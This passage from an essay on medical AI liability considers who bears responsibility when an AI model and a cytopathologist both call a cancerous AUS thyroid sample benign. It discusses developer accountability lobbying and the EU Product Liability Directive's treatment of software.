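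Knowing who signed the report doesn't settle who is liable. Suppose a model calls the 52-year-old patient's AUS sample benign, the cytopathologist agrees, and a cancer appears two years later. The patient's lawyers could argue that the cytopathologist read the slide carelessly, that the laboratory never tested the system on AUS, or that the developer knew about a weakness and didn't disclose it. If the laboratory used a general-purpose chatbot, the provider could reply that it had never offered the product for diagnosis.

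*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their tools. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument is persuasive for training data and hidden changes to a model, which a hospital can't inspect. It is less persuasive for local stains, scanners and patients, which the laboratory knows better than any developer.

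In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will be able to claim against the software's maker without proving negligence, but will generally still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm. That could be difficult when a cytopathologist also looked at the slide and agreed with the model. The log would then matter a great deal, because it could show which version the laboratory used, what the model suggested and whether the cytopathologist had first called the sample AUS.
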